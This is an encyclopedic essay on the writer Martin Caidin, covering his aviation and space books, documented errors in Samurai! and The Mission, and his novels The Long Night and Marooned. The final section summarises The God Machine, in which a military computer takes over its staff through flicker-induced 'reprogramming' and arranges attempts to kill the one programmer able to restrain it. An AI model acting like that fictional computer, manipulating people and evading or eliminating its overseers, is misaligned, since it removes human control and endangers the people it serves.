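# Martin Caidin, aviation writer, space journalist and science fiction novelist

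## Caidin's career in aviation, war and space writing

Martin Caidin (1927–1997) was an American writer and pilot who published popular nonfiction about military aircraft, air war and spaceflight from 1950 until the year of his death. From 1956 he also wrote novels, many of which drew on the same subjects. They include *The Long Night* (1956), about a city after a nuclear attack; *Marooned* (1964), about an astronaut stuck in orbit, which became a Hollywood film; *The God Machine* (1968), about a military computer that controls people; and *Cyborg* (1972), the source of the television series *The Six Million Dollar Man*.

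Nobody has yet written a full biography of Caidin. Most of the available information comes from short reference entries, library notes and magazine pieces, some of which repeat each other or stories Caidin told about himself. *A hell of a character*, a recent overview of his career in The Space Review, leaves open how much of his public persona was real.

### Magazines, rockets and the Cape

NASA's *Martin Caidin*, a short biographical page, gives the usual story that Caidin was an orphan, then prints a correction from his daughter Pam. She says only his mother died, when he was two. His father remarried, the new wife did not want the boy, and he went into an orphanage. At fifteen he ran away and lived on his own in New York City, writing for magazines. Pam says she does not know all the details, but her account is more specific than the usual one and comes from within the family.

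SNAC's *Caidin, Martin, 1927-1997*, a database entry that gathers descriptions from several libraries, separately supports the magazine work. Its University of Wyoming description lists Caidin, who turned sixteen in September 1943, as a writer for two aviation magazines, *Air News* and *Air Tech*, from 1943 to 1945. Another description, from Arizona State University, lists him as their editor.

Caidin's first book, *Jets, Rockets and Guided Missiles*, written with David C. Cooke, appeared in 1950. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Caidin, Martin* lists it first in its dated bibliography and includes a 1954 revised edition titled *Rockets and Missiles*. The Space Review dates the start of his writing career to the mid-1950s, which is too late for both the magazines and this book. *Worlds in Space* followed in 1954. The New York Times reviewed it, a considerable success for an author still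 in his twenties.

According to NASA, Caidin was at Cape Canaveral, the Florida launch site, in 1955 with the team of Wernher von Braun, the German-born engineer who developed rockets for the US Army. NASA doesn't give his title or employer, so he could have been anything from a staff member to a reporter. He had not settled permanently in Florida, as the retired army colonel Francis R. Stevens recalled in his 1998 memoir, *My Father and I and Saburo Sakai*, that Caidin lived on Long Island in 1963. In later years he lived near the Cape and was a regular in the bars of Cocoa Beach. He also ran a firm, Martin Caidin Associates, that supplied radio and television with information on aviation and space.

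Caidin began publishing war books in the same years. He wrote *Zero!* (1956), about the Japanese side of the Pacific air war, with Masatake Okumiya, a former Japanese officer, and Jiro Horikoshi, who had designed the Zero fighter. For the US armed services, he sorted through what NASA describes as hundreds of thousands of photographs to produce two pictorial histories, *Air Force* (1957) and *Golden Wings* (1960), the second on the Navy and Marine Corps. He spent five weeks living and flying with the Air Force's jet display team for *Thunderbirds*. NYS Literary Tree's *Martin Caidin* dates *Black Thursday*, his account of the American raid on Schweinfurt, to 1960 and *Overture to Space* to 1963. He also wrote books on single aircraft, including the B-17 bomber, the P-47 and P-38 fighters and the C-130 transport, and many on space, such as *Vanguard!*, *Spaceport U.S.A.* and *The Man-in-Space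 Dictionary*.

In 1964 the director Frank Capra wanted to call a documentary *Rendezvous in Space*, which was already the name of a book by Caidin, though the film was not based on it. According to Wyoming Public Media, Caidin let him have the title for a spaghetti dinner and some Italian wine.

Fiction was a sideline for Caidin for a decade, and his second novel, *Marooned*, came eight years after *The Long Night*. The Encyclopedia's bibliography then lists ten new novels between 1967 and 1972, two in every year but 1970. Their settings include a Moon landing, a space station, the deep sea and the Cape. In *The Cape* (1971), saboteurs blow up a fuelled Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon, inside its assembly building. Caidin knew that crews never fuelled the rocket indoors, so he had to devise a plot that put the propellant there. The Space Review finds his characters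 thin and calls him a much weaker writer than the novelists whose hard-drinking public manner he shared, while the Encyclopedia credits him with narrative drive and expert handling of technical detail.

### The argument of the space books

Caidin wrote *Worlds in Space* before anyone had put a satellite into orbit. The book laid out a sequence for the decades ahead, starting with a space station, followed by a colony on the Moon and then journeys to the planets. Caidin argued for building a station because of its value to science, and did not think it would be of military use. He admitted that he was speculating, but argued that speculation was hard to avoid with a technology so close to its first flight.

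Five years later, and two years after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, he published *War for the Moon* (1959). The London edition of 1960 had the milder title *Race for the Moon*. Both titles presented spaceflight as a contest between states, whereas the earlier book had presented it as a program of exploration. He also wrote about the Soviet side of the contest. In 1962 he co-wrote *I Am Eagle* with the Soviet cosmonaut Gherman Titov, and in his novel *No Man's World* (1967) the Soviets reach the Moon first.

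Caidin's space journalism was as much forecasting as reporting. He took hardware that engineers had designed or were testing, assumed it would work, and described what people would do with it. In his novels he did the same, but had something go wrong.

### The pilot

Caidin flew much of what he wrote about. In 1961 he was one of the pilots who flew a formation of B-17s, four-engined American bombers of the Second World War, across the Atlantic, and he wrote about the trip in *Everything But the Flak*. NASA also credits him with stunt flying for three war films, *The War Lover*, *The Longest Day* and *The Battle of Britain*.

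His best-known aircraft was a Junkers Ju 52, a three-engined German transport built in 1936. He bought it, restored it, named it Iron Annie and flew it at air shows in Florida in the 1970s and 1980s. He wrote about it in two 1979 books, as history in *The Saga of Iron Annie* and as fiction in *Jericho 52*. In November 1981 he flew it while nineteen people walked on one wing, which most accounts call a world record. The figure appears in Caidin's own *Ragwings and Heavy Iron* (1984), and neither The Space Review nor Wyoming Public Media names another source for it. In 1984 he sold the aircraft to Lufthansa, the German airline, which renamed it Tempelhof and used it for special flights. The Space Review describes it as still flying, but Lufthansa has since retired it, and it went on display at Frankfurt Airport in 2026.

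In the mid-1980s he hosted *Face to Face*, a television talk show on which he confronted leaders of extremist groups, including the American Nazi Party and Aryan Nations. He continued to write novels, and also wrote two Indiana Jones books in 1993 and a Buck Rogers novel in 1995 on commission.

From the mid-1980s he also claimed to have telekinesis, the ability to move objects by thought. He said he could turn "energy wheels", light rotors balanced on a point, which a slight draft can also turn. Loyd Auerbach, a parapsychologist and friend who sometimes appeared with him at demonstrations and workshops, endorsed the claim without reservation in a 2004 column for the magazine *Fate*. James Randi, a stage magician who investigated paranormal claims, offered in 1994 to test him, but no test took place. Randi wrote in 2004 that Caidin had refused "even the simplest of proposed control protocols"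 while complaining that Randi would not test him. Caidin had died seven years earlier and could not reply, so the explanation for why no test took place rests largely on Randi's word. The claim still needed a controlled demonstration, and Auerbach's endorsement does not replace one.

### *Samurai!* and the limits of a ghostwritten memoir

Enough later research exists on two of the war books to test Caidin as a historian. *Samurai!* (1957) is the first-person story of Saburo Sakai, a Japanese navy fighter pilot. Caidin wrote the English text from notes that the Japanese journalist Fred Saito took while interviewing Sakai. In his foreword, Caidin wrote that Sakai fought in more than two hundred air combats. The book credits Sakai with 64 victories and with shooting down an American B-29 bomber at night, hours before Japan's surrender in August 1945.

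That night battle did not happen. The historian Henry Sakaida, who wrote *Winged Samurai* (1985) after studying Sakai's records and interviewing him, asked Sakai about it and found him just as surprised. Sakai told him that he had never flown at night and that the Ensign Kawachi who joins him in the scene did not exist. Daniel Ford, a writer on air war, had reached the same conclusion without relying on Sakai's memory. He explains in *Rethinking the Sakai myths*, on Warbird's Forum, that the Americans lost no B-29 that night.

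Other errors are smaller and harder to attribute. In the book, Sakai shoots down Curtiss P-36 fighters in February 1942, when there were none in the theater, and is wounded over Guadalcanal on August 7, 1942, by gunners in Avenger torpedo bombers, which were in fact Dauntless dive bombers. Sakaida blamed Caidin for the P-36s, since a pilot looking down on a formation could hardly confuse that aircraft's blunt radial engine with the pointed nose of the P-40. Ford is more careful about the Avengers, and allows that Sakai himself may have named them in the 1950s and corrected the mistake later. The book is right about its central episode. Badly wounded and half blind, Sakai did fly for nearly five hours back to his base at Rabaul, and Sakaida later traced the American gunners who had hit him.

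In his foreword, Caidin rightly dismissed the wartime legend that the American pilot Colin Kelly had sunk the battleship *Haruna*. But as Ford points out in Warbird's Forum's *Saburo Sakai*, he repeated another legend, that Sakai had shot down Kelly's bomber. Barrett Tillman, an aviation historian who interviewed Sakai three times, confirms in HistoryNet's *Samurai of the Air* that Sakai took part in the attack, but Sakai was not among the five pilots credited.

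The figure of 64 victories is still disputed. Tillman reports that Sakai never claimed a specific number, that his logbook showed encounters with more than seventy Allied aircraft, and that some historians put his true score nearer fifteen. Japanese units overclaimed heavily, and the navy stopped crediting individual victories in 1943, so no exact total can be established from the records. Wikiwand, a copy of Wikipedia and a weak source for this, summarizes a 1998 interview in which Sakai said the number was made up, perhaps as an allusion to the duels of the swordsman Miyamoto Musashi, but was "not far off" the real one. In the same interview he said he had not met Caidin before the book came out. A caption to Stevens's memoir still gives 64.

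Caidin copyrighted the English edition in his own name, and Sakai said late in life that he had received no American royalties. Ford calls this theft, but Sakai told Tillman that the friendships the book had brought him in America made the arrangement worthwhile.

These critics are not fully independent, since Tillman published Sakaida's book and Ford draws on it. But Sakai's denial and the American loss records both contradict the night battle, which is the worst error. If Sakai did not supply it, either Saito or Caidin did, though nobody has shown which. Ford's general verdict that in Caidin's workshop "speed generally trumped accuracy" fits a method of working from Saito's notes without checking the result with Sakai.

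### *The Mission* and Lyndon Johnson's medal

*The Mission* (1964), which Caidin wrote with Edward Hymoff, is about the events of June 9, 1942. On that day Lyndon Johnson, then a Texas congressman and naval reserve officer, flew as an observer on an American raid against the Japanese base at Lae, New Guinea. General Douglas MacArthur later gave him the Silver Star, a medal for gallantry in action. Caidin and Hymoff wrote that Japanese fighters attacked Johnson's B-26 bomber, and they quoted two of its crew describing him as calm under fire.

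Stevens saw the book being written. His father had died on the raid in another B-26, the *Wabash Cannonball*, after taking the seat that Johnson had meant to use. In January 1964, less than two months after Johnson became president, the White House told Stevens to telephone Caidin. Stevens found Caidin and his co-author in a New York hotel suite, its walls covered with notes and photographs, where they planned to stay until they finished. Caidin showed him pictures of his father's aircraft going down and a detailed letter from Sakai, who had shot it down.

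For the loss of the *Wabash Cannonball*, Caidin had photographs and the enemy pilot's testimony, which was better evidence than most popular histories of the time had. But he was also writing quickly about a sitting president, whose office helped him reach people connected with the story.

All sides agree that a generator failed on Johnson's aircraft and that the pilot turned back before reaching the target. They disagree about whether the plane met enemy fighters first. According to the medal citation, eight fighters intercepted the formation as it neared the target, and Johnson always maintained that his plane came under fire. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Silver Star Airplane Ride* (2001) cites Johnson's own diary entry for that day, which records the generator failure and a half-hour flight on the remaining generator but mentions no fighters. History News Network's *LBJ's Lies About His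 War Record* cites the gunner Bob Marshall, by then the last living member of the crew, who told CNN that the aircraft never came under fire and that someone had made the story up. Tillman doubts that Johnson came within 80 miles of Lae.

Marshall's memory alone would not outweigh those of the two crewmen in *The Mission*, since all three were recalling the flight decades later. Johnson's diary is stronger evidence because he wrote it at the time and had no reason to leave out an attack that would have been the most dramatic event of his tour. The evidence is now clearly against Caidin and Hymoff's account of the attack, which was the one thing that made the flight worth a book. Ford notes that Robert Caro repeated their version in *Means of Ascent* (1990), a volume of his much-admired biography of Johnson.

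### Conflicts in the biographical record

Accounts of Caidin's own life need the same checking, most plainly on the number of his books. *Martin Caidin papers*, the catalogue of his archive at the University of Wyoming's American Heritage Center, gives a total of more than fifty works of fiction and nonfiction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts over eighty works of nonfiction alone. NASA puts the total at about 160, and the *Martin Caidin* page on Open Library, a catalogue that users can edit, lists 173 "works".

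The estimates differ partly because people count different things. Several books appeared under two titles, and *Marooned* exists in two versions. Without these duplicates, the Encyclopedia's bibliography contains 32 novels, and it omits at least one, *The Last Dogfight* (1974). If the Encyclopedia's nonfiction figure is right, the total is well over a hundred. That would make the estimate of fifty too low, and the estimate of 160 probably includes reissues or books to which he only contributed.

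Caidin's first fiction dates from 1956, when Dodd, Mead published *The Long Night*. The American Heritage Center incorrectly gives the year as 1957.

His role in founding the American Astronautical Society, which promotes spaceflight, is less certain. The Encyclopedia states that he founded it in 1953, while David Darling's *Caidin, Martin (1927–1997)* calls him a cofounder. Neither names another founder, and Darling's entry may not be independent evidence, since it otherwise follows the Encyclopedia's closely. "Cofounder" is the safer term because it does not credit him alone.

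The Arizona State description also states, almost certainly wrongly, that Caidin served as a pilot in the Second World War. He turned eighteen on September 14, 1945, twelve days after Japan signed the surrender. The Space Review says he was too young to serve, and the dates of his magazine work strongly support this. Readers of *Samurai!* or *Thunderbolt!* might easily have assumed that he had served.

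Caidin's papers at the American Heritage Center in Laramie could settle much of this. They fill 45 boxes, date from 1940 to 1993 and are open to any researcher. Caidin and his wife Dee Dee, who acted as his agent, sent material there between 1968 and 1994. For *The Cape* alone, the catalogue lists an edited draft, character sketches, working notes and a plan of the plot's continuity. This contradicts the legend, repeated by NASA, that he had a photographic memory and that his typed first drafts were his finished manuscripts. The manuscript files include *The Mission* and *Zero!* but not *Samurai!*, so the contracts and letters are the better place to look for that book's royalty terms and for any sign of who added the night battle.

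## The Long Night and Marooned, disaster novels built from reporting

Caidin based his first two novels, *The Long Night* (1956) and *Marooned* (1964), on technical subjects he knew from his other work. A note in his *Almost Midnight* (1971), quoted in Paul Brians's catalogue of atomic war fiction, *Nuclear Holocausts Bibliography*, identifies him as a "nuclear warfare specialist" for New York State from 1950 to 1954. The note comes from Caidin's own book, so it isn't independent evidence.

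### Harrington after the bomb

*The Long Night* begins with a surprise attack on more than a hundred American cities. Caidin sets the story in one of them, the fictional Harrington, and first shows the explosion through several citizens' experiences. Civil defense, the government plans and volunteer services meant to protect civilians from air or nuclear attack, then limits some of the damage. But a firestorm, which Caidin describes in great detail, kills most of the people in the shelters.

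A firestorm is a mass fire so large that its rising hot air draws in strong winds from all sides. It starts as thousands of separate fires. The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites paper, curtains and dry wood over a wide area, and the blast that follows breaks gas pipes and overturns stoves. Where buildings stand close together, the fires join. The hot gas above them rises in one column, which slightly lowers the air pressure at street level and pulls in cooler air. This wind brings more oxygen, so the fire burns hotter, lifts more air and strengthens the wind.

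Because the wind blows inward, a firestorm spreads less than other large fires, but it burns nearly everything inside its edge. It needs a large area alight at once, plenty of fuel and little natural wind. A strong natural wind tilts the column and drives the fire forward as a front instead.

A basement gives some protection against blast and radiation, but little against a long fire overhead. Carbon monoxide seeps in from the burning buildings while the masonry slowly heats up, so people can die of the gas before the heat reaches them. In Harrington, the people in the shelters likewise suffocate and then burn.

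Above ground, the emergency services do better, partly because they use force. A crowd panics over sick children who may carry radioactive contamination, and blocks the route of a vehicle carrying medical supplies. The policeman guarding the vehicle remembers his revulsion at killing in the Korean War, but he shoots two people dead to clear the way. In a subplot, a young man who thinks only of finding his fiancée has to be forced into relief work. Caidin gives the policeman a conscience but sides with the emergency plan against anyone who puts private fears or wishes first.

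Harrington soon has water and power again. More than fourteen million Americans have died, but Caidin insists in the last line that "this city lived". He supports this by citing Coventry and Hamburg, which recovered from heavy bombing in the Second World War. The comparison is weak, because both cities could draw on help from places the bombers had not hit. Harrington would be competing with a hundred other ruined cities for doctors, food and spare parts. By 1956 the United States and the Soviet Union had also tested hydrogen bombs, which would destroy far more of a city.

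Brians finds the description of the bomb's effects powerful "if artless", and recommends comparing the book with Philip Wylie's *Tomorrow!* (1954). According to Brians's *Nuclear Holocausts* (2016), Wylie spends most of his novel on the characters and their attitudes to civil defense before any bomb falls. Caidin starts with the attack, so his readers judge civil defense by its results. Brians also says that writers tend to avoid concrete details of suffering in an atomic attack, and he counts Wylie as a partial exception. Caidin's shelter scenes are another exception.

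Author Wars' page on *The Long Night* lists an early review by P. Schuyler Miller in the July 1956 issue of the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*.

### The real fire raids

In 1960, four years after the novel, Caidin published histories of two fire raids. *The Night Hamburg Died* is about the British bombing of Hamburg in July 1943, which started a firestorm that suffocated many people in cellar shelters. *A Torch to the Enemy* is about the American attack on Tokyo on the night of March 9–10, 1945, when B-29s dropped incendiaries that burned about sixteen square miles of the city. A strong wind was blowing in Tokyo, and the fire there behaved more like a moving front than Hamburg's did.

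The novel came out before the history, so Caidin did not adapt it from the finished history. He already knew about Hamburg in 1956, since he used its recovery to make Harrington's believable. The deaths in Hamburg's cellars were also the obvious precedent for those in Harrington's shelters.

Kirkus Reviews praised the "terse documentation" of *Black Thursday*, his third bombing history of 1960, and described how weather reports, mission briefings and the work of ground crews build tension before the raid. The reviewer also admired the book's "amazing impression of omniscience", but that quality is a reason for caution because *Samurai!* includes an invented night battle. Scenes and conversations in the fire-raid books need checking against other histories before anyone relies on them.

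Caidin returned to future war in *When War Comes* (1972). He was still working on the subject in 1975, almost twenty years after *The Long Night*, when he wrote an outline called "Firestorm!". The American Heritage Center has the outline and ten manuscript chapters of *When War Comes*.

### Why Pruett cannot come down

Major Richard Pruett, the astronaut in *Marooned*, flies a Mercury capsule, the one-man craft in which the first Americans orbited the Earth. He is on an invented final Mercury mission, just before the two-man Gemini capsule enters service. After almost 48 orbits, or nearly three days, he tries to fire the retrorockets, which should slow the craft so that it falls out of orbit, but they don't ignite.

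He needs only a small change of speed. An object in a circular orbit moves at v = √(GM/r), where r is its distance from the Earth's center and GM, a measure of the Earth's gravity, is 398,600 km³/s². At a height of 200 kilometers, r is about 6,571 kilometers and v is 7.79 kilometers per second, or 28,000 kilometers per hour.

To come home, an astronaut only has to slow down enough for the far side of his orbit to dip into the atmosphere, where air resistance slows him further and brings him down. Suppose he aims for an ellipse whose lowest point is at ground level. Half the length of that ellipse, a, is 6,471 kilometers, and the speed at its highest point is √(GM(2/r − 1/a)), or 7.73 kilometers per second. That is about 60 meters per second slower than he was already going, a change of less than 1 percent and roughly the cruising speed of a light aircraft. Mercury's three retrorockets slowed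 the capsule by more than twice that, which made the descent steeper and the landing point easier to predict.

Pruett has no other way to slow down. A Mercury capsule's small jets could rotate it but not change its orbit. Gemini was the first spacecraft that could, according to The Space Review's *A tale of two Martins*.

The orbit will eventually decay. Even at that height, a trace of air slows the capsule slightly on every circuit, so it sinks into denser air and loses height faster. Pruett has three days of oxygen left, according to Kirkus Reviews (1964). A reader's review on Goodreads' *Marooned* page, which quotes the text at length, puts his death fourteen hours before the capsule starts to fall, even if he uses every trick he knows to stretch his oxygen.

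Caidin spends a page on the design of the retrorockets and twice calls the system "foolproof", with backups for its backups, before adding that it failed. The Space Review counts about six dozen solid-fuel retrorockets on real Mercury and Gemini craft, none of which failed. A more likely problem was that the craft would be pointing the wrong way. In 1960 an early Soviet test craft fired its braking engine while facing the wrong direction and climbed to a higher orbit, where it stayed for years.

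### Reporting as plot

Mercury Control asks Pruett to go over the whole flight in his mind, in case he remembers a mistake that would explain the failure. This gives Caidin a reason for long flashbacks, in which Pruett recalls hanging around an airfield as a teenager, flying in Korea and training as an astronaut. The Oikofuge blog post *Martin Caidin: Marooned* describes the result as partly a history of the early Space Race that includes nearly every real Mercury and Vostok launch.

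The book also has appendices with orbital calculations, which Oikofuge says working spaceflight engineers did. One Space Review article counts eleven appendices and another counts six. Caidin liked to say that the Mercury astronaut Wally Schirra had found just one technical error in the book and refused to tell him what it was. Caidin is the only source for that story, and Schirra was a known prankster.

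Kirkus Reviews called *Marooned* an "electronic novel" in which computers, guidance systems and launching specifications had replaced "food, love and labor", and mocked the climax as a "launchpad cavalry charge".

For the rescue, Pruett's friend Jim Dougherty persuades NASA to launch the first crewed Gemini within days. He flies it alone to leave a seat for Pruett. The rescue depends on a crewed Gemini flight, a pilot-controlled rendezvous and a spacewalk, none of which had happened when the book came out in June 1964.

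Computers help with the first part of the job, putting the rescue craft into the same orbital plane as its target. The booster has to do this because turning an orbit sideways takes far more fuel than a small capsule carries. In a passage that Oikofuge quotes as typical of both versions of the novel, an engineer explains how the team will program the booster's guidance to correct its direction during the climb. In the real Mercury program, computers in Maryland used readings from radar stations around the world to calculate the orbit and the time for retrofire. Controllers could use such calculations to predict when Pruett would fall from orbit, but not to bring him down.

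Caidin has people make the decisions. He lingers on the moment when the flight director asks each controller in turn whether the mission can proceed and each answers "Go". The machines have no will of their own, unlike the computer in *The God Machine* four years later.

The Soviet Union also launches a rescue, hoping for a propaganda victory. Its cosmonaut, Andrei Yakovlev, reaches Pruett and is confident he can save him, but then helps Dougherty do it by lighting the scene with his spotlights. Oikofuge identifies Yakovlev's craft as a Voskhod. It was more likely a Vostok, since the Soviet Union did not announce the name Voskhod until October 1964, four months after the book appeared.

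The Space Review also argues that the novel changed a real mission. In January 1965, less than three months before the planned launch of Gemini 3, NASA headquarters ordered a new flight plan with three maneuvers that would leave the craft in a "fail-safe" orbit. Even if the retrorockets failed, the craft would fall back to Earth while the crew still had oxygen. This plan addressed exactly the problem Pruett faces in the novel, and NASA used it again on Gemini 4 before dropping it. But the main evidence for a link to the novel is that the order came about half a year after publication. The passage that The Space Review quotes from a NASA history does not name the book, and mission planners would have known without reading it that a retrorocket might fail.

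### The film and the second novel

Frank Capra was preparing a film of *Marooned* in 1965. Julian Scheer, NASA's head of public affairs, tried to keep the agency from helping, and wrote in an internal memo that NASA would be better off if nobody made the picture. Capra gave up when Columbia Pictures offered him only three million dollars. John Sturges eventually directed it on a budget of at least eight million, from a screenplay by Mayo Simon, with Caidin as technical adviser. By then NASA's contractors were helping to design the sets. The film opened in November 1969, four months after the first Moon landing, and won an Academy Award for its visual effects.

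Mercury was out of date by then, so Simon moved the story to an Apollo spacecraft returning from a space station. Caidin credited Simon and rewrote his novel to match, though he changed some details.

| | 1964 novel | 1969 film | 1969 novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranded craft | Mercury, one astronaut | Apollo, three astronauts | Apollo, three astronauts |
| Failure | Retrorockets | Main engine | Main engine |
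| American rescue craft | Gemini | X-RV, a lifting body | X-RV, a lifting body |
| Soviet craft | Probably Vostok | Voskhod | Soyuz |
| Soviet help | Lights the scene | Brings oxygen | Helps move the astronauts |
| Outcome | Pruett lives | Pruett dies, two live | Pruett dies, two live |

A lifting body is an aircraft that gets its lift from the shape of its fuselage instead of wings. In October 1965 *Aviation Week* printed a drawing by the manufacturer Martin Marietta of a lifting body aiding an Apollo craft, labeled NORS, for National Orbital Rescue Service. The Space Review suggests that Caidin saw the drawing and remembered it when he revised the novel. His papers contain an undated manuscript with "NORS" in its title, so he knew the acronym at some point, but this doesn't show that the idea for the film's rescue craft was his.

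The new failure is harder to believe than the old one. The Apollo main engine burned two chemicals that ignite on contact, so it needed no ignition system. If it did fail, four small thrusters could take over. The Space Review's *Saving Colonel Pruett* puts their combined thrust at about a fiftieth of the main engine's, so a 19-second burn would take roughly 17 minutes. In the story, the thrusters have too little fuel left, which surprises Pruett even though he has the fuel gauges in front of him.

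A shortage of thruster fuel was possible. The first crew of Skylab, NASA's real space station, used 574 of the 606 kilograms in their standard thruster tanks, but their craft carried another 689 kilograms for such an emergency. NASA engineers had also already written down a procedure for Apollo in which the crew would use up the service module's thruster fuel, cast off that module and finish slowing down with the command module's own small jets. Caidin and Simon overlooked this procedure in the second novel, although Caidin had based the first on engineers' calculations.

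The film also changes the role of authority. NASA's head of manned spaceflight, Charles Keith, opposes the rescue because neither the X-RV nor its booster is approved to carry people. The president overrules him, and Keith throws out pages of compulsory checks to launch the rocket in time. Dougherty takes off through the eye of a hurricane. Pruett goes outside and dies so the other two will have enough oxygen, although The Space Review points out that opening the hatch also empties the cabin of air.

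### Did *Marooned* inspire Apollo-Soyuz?

In July 1975 an American Apollo and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reports that *Marooned* has received credit for inspiring the mission, and EBSCO's *Apollo-Soyuz Test Project* says the idea came "in part" from the film. The best source for checking this claim is *The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), NASA's official history of the mission, which quotes the officials' letters and memoranda.

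The American proposals came first. NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, wrote to the Soviet Academy of Sciences in April 1969 to invite experiments for American spacecraft. On October 10, a month before the film's premiere, he suggested to the Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh, that the two countries take on "major complementary tasks" in space. A US government committee formed late that year discussed compatible docking equipment, which would let each side rescue the other's crews. Paine raised the docking idea with a senior Soviet space official, Anatoliy Blagonravov, over dinner in New York on April 24, 1970.

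Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, brought the film into the talks after seeing it at a special showing in early spring 1970. In Moscow on May 11 and 12, he met Keldysh, the deputy science minister Dzhermen Gvishiani and a group of younger scientists. He first confronted them with press articles about their failure to answer NASA's offers, then described the plot of *Marooned*. He recalled that it "came to them as a visible and distinct shock" that an American film had a Soviet cosmonaut as its hero.

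The Soviets told Handler they were already preparing replies to Paine, which he understood would cover scientific data, communications and weather satellites. His suggestion of a shared docking mechanism caused considerable discussion. Keldysh and Gvishiani were sympathetic but had to consult higher authorities. In July a Soviet embassy official told Handler that the Academy was ready to discuss docking, and formal talks began in Moscow that October.

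The history therefore supports a modest version of the claim. The film gave Handler a vivid argument at a useful moment, but the docking proposal predated his visit, and nothing in *The Partnership* shows that the film changed the Soviet answer. The quoted account of the showing comes from a 1974 letter in which Handler also remembered one stranded astronaut instead of three.

NASA's planners also did not base their case on the kind of rescue in the film. In August 1970 James Leroy Roberts, of the agency's manned spaceflight office, judged a Soyuz rescue of an Apollo crew "highly improbable". A Soyuz had little room for three extra people, and the two craft usually flew in different orbits. Roberts saw little reason to develop common docking equipment for rescue alone and thought it more promising for visits to space stations. Ezell and Ezell report that Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international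 affairs, warned journalists before the October talks not to make too much of space rescue. The project then moved forward for political reasons, as President Nixon hoped a joint flight would help ease the Cold War, according to Astronomy's *50 years since the 'Handshake in Space'*.

Deke Slayton, one of the American crew in 1975, later called the film one of the things that brought the flight closer. He also wrote, wrongly, that a cosmonaut rescues the astronaut in the 1964 novel. The scene Handler described in Moscow, in which a cosmonaut leaves his ship to bring oxygen to an American, is in the film, for which Simon wrote the screenplay, but not in the novel. The 1964 novel did have a Soviet pilot helping an American in orbit, five years before the film, but the evidence for any influence on the talks concerns only the film.

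## The God Machine, a novel about a military computer that controls people

By 1968 the United States had relied on computers for air defense for several years. The Air Force completed its SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) network in 1963. Radar stations sent readings over telephone lines to IBM computers that weighed about 250 tons each and stood in windowless concrete buildings. Operators watched screens in dim light and picked out aircraft with a light-sensitive pointer. The computer could then steer an interceptor through its autopilot, though an officer still decided whether to attack. In 1966 NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, opened a command center inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, where steel buildings stand on springs to absorb the shock of a nuclear explosion.

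*The God Machine*, which Dutton published on March 29, 1968, is about a military computer far more capable than the ones in *Marooned*. Those computers do calculations for flight controllers, who make the decisions. The computer in the new novel takes over decision-making by gaining control of the staff.

### Steve Rand and Project 79

Public accounts of the plot are mostly reviews and readers' summaries, which quote little of the text. They agree on the outline but differ on some details, including what the government wants the computer for.

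Steve Rand, the narrator, is a gifted mathematician whom the government recruits young, through a program called Project Pied Piper. The blurb reprinted on PaperBackSwap's *The God Machine* calls him the "hottest hacker of them all", which sounds more like the 1989 paperback than the 1968 original. *"The God Machine" by Martin Caidin (1968)* (2021), a review on a personal blog, describes him as fresh out of college. BookFever's *The God Machine*, a bookseller's note, says he has spent his whole working life on Project 79. This is the name of both the secret program and the computer it produces.

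According to a reader's summary on ThriftBooks' *The God Machine* page, the computer is under Cheyenne Mountain, and its managers want it to sift every source of intelligence and detect enemy plans before they are carried out. In *Reading Room*, his review column for the magazine *If*, the science fiction writer Lester del Rey (1969) described a larger role, handling the entire American war effort. The fan-written TV Tropes page *Martin Caidin* adds that the computer has secret directives to find a winning solution to the "game" of the Cold War. The accounts are compatible if the government gave the project one purpose openly and another in secret, but only the fan page mentions the secret one.

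Del Rey adds that the builders load the computer with everything people know. To protect it from human tampering, they make it almost invulnerable and, in his words, "totally autocratic."

One character doubts that anyone can load a machine with the world's knowledge. In a passage quoted in the 2021 blog review, he objects that much of this knowledge is unverifiable opinion and that a computer working from it will get distorted answers. He quotes a man named Selig Albracht, who said that a brain given such a task would "throw up in the programming room." This is a sensible warning about bad data, but the disaster in the plot comes from the computer learning how to control people from a real event it witnesses.

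According to the fan page, the turning point comes when an accident puts Rand out of action. He is the only programmer with both the experience to distrust the machine and the authority to restrain it. While he is away, the computer observes an epileptic seizure and concludes that it can change human behavior from outside. It has no weapons and no direct control over anything beyond its installation, but according to the ThriftBooks summary it has detailed data on human factors, the study of how people perceive, react and make mistakes, and uses them to "reprogram" the staff.

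Rand then has a series of nearly fatal accidents, followed by open attempts to murder him. According to the BookFever note, the men trying to kill him are under the machine's control. He can't prove what is happening or tell whom to trust, because the computer has already reached long-time advisers, friends and lovers. The Kirkus review, *The God Machine* (1968), describes a computer that can do everything except lie or fabricate. That limit would do little to protect Rand, since the people the computer controls could lie for it.

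The book starts in the middle of this, with an attempt on Rand's life. David Vineyard (2016), in *Two by Martin Caidin*, reports that Rand finds two allies inside the project, a security agent and a mathematician. In the final attack, which the ThriftBooks reader calls suicidal, Rand has to get through the machine's lethal radioactive core to destroy it.

### Flicker vertigo and hypnosis

Caidin based the computer's method of control on flicker vertigo, a hazard he would have known as a pilot. It is disorientation caused by a light flashing at certain steady rates. Pilots experience it when they look at the sun through a turning propeller or rotor, whose blades cut the light into pulses. The flashes per second equal the number of blades times the revolutions per minute, divided by 60. Flicker vertigo is most likely between about 4 and 20 flashes per second.

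A two-bladed propeller idling at 600 revolutions per minute produces 20 flashes per second, the top of that range. At a cruising speed of 2,400 revolutions per minute it produces 80, which the eye sees as steady light. The risk to an airplane pilot is therefore greatest when the engine is turning slowly, as on a descent toward a low sun. Helicopter rotors turn much more slowly, so they can stay in the range throughout a flight. Two blades at 400 revolutions per minute produce about 13 flashes per second.

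Most people who are affected feel dizzy, sick or confused, and recover when they look away or change the engine speed. Seizures are much rarer, because only about one person in four thousand has photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing light can trigger them, most often at 15 to 25 flashes per second. The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter studied the effect in the 1940s by flashing lights at volunteers while recording their brains' electrical activity. Some had seizure-like responses, and many others saw moving colors and patterns.

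Caidin was therefore right that a machine with a lamp or a screen could disturb the brain with light alone. In December 1997, an episode of the Japanese cartoon *Pokémon* flashed red and blue about twelve times a second, and nearly seven hundred viewers went to hospital. Flicker can confuse a person or cause a seizure, but it can't carry instructions to change loyalties or kill someone.

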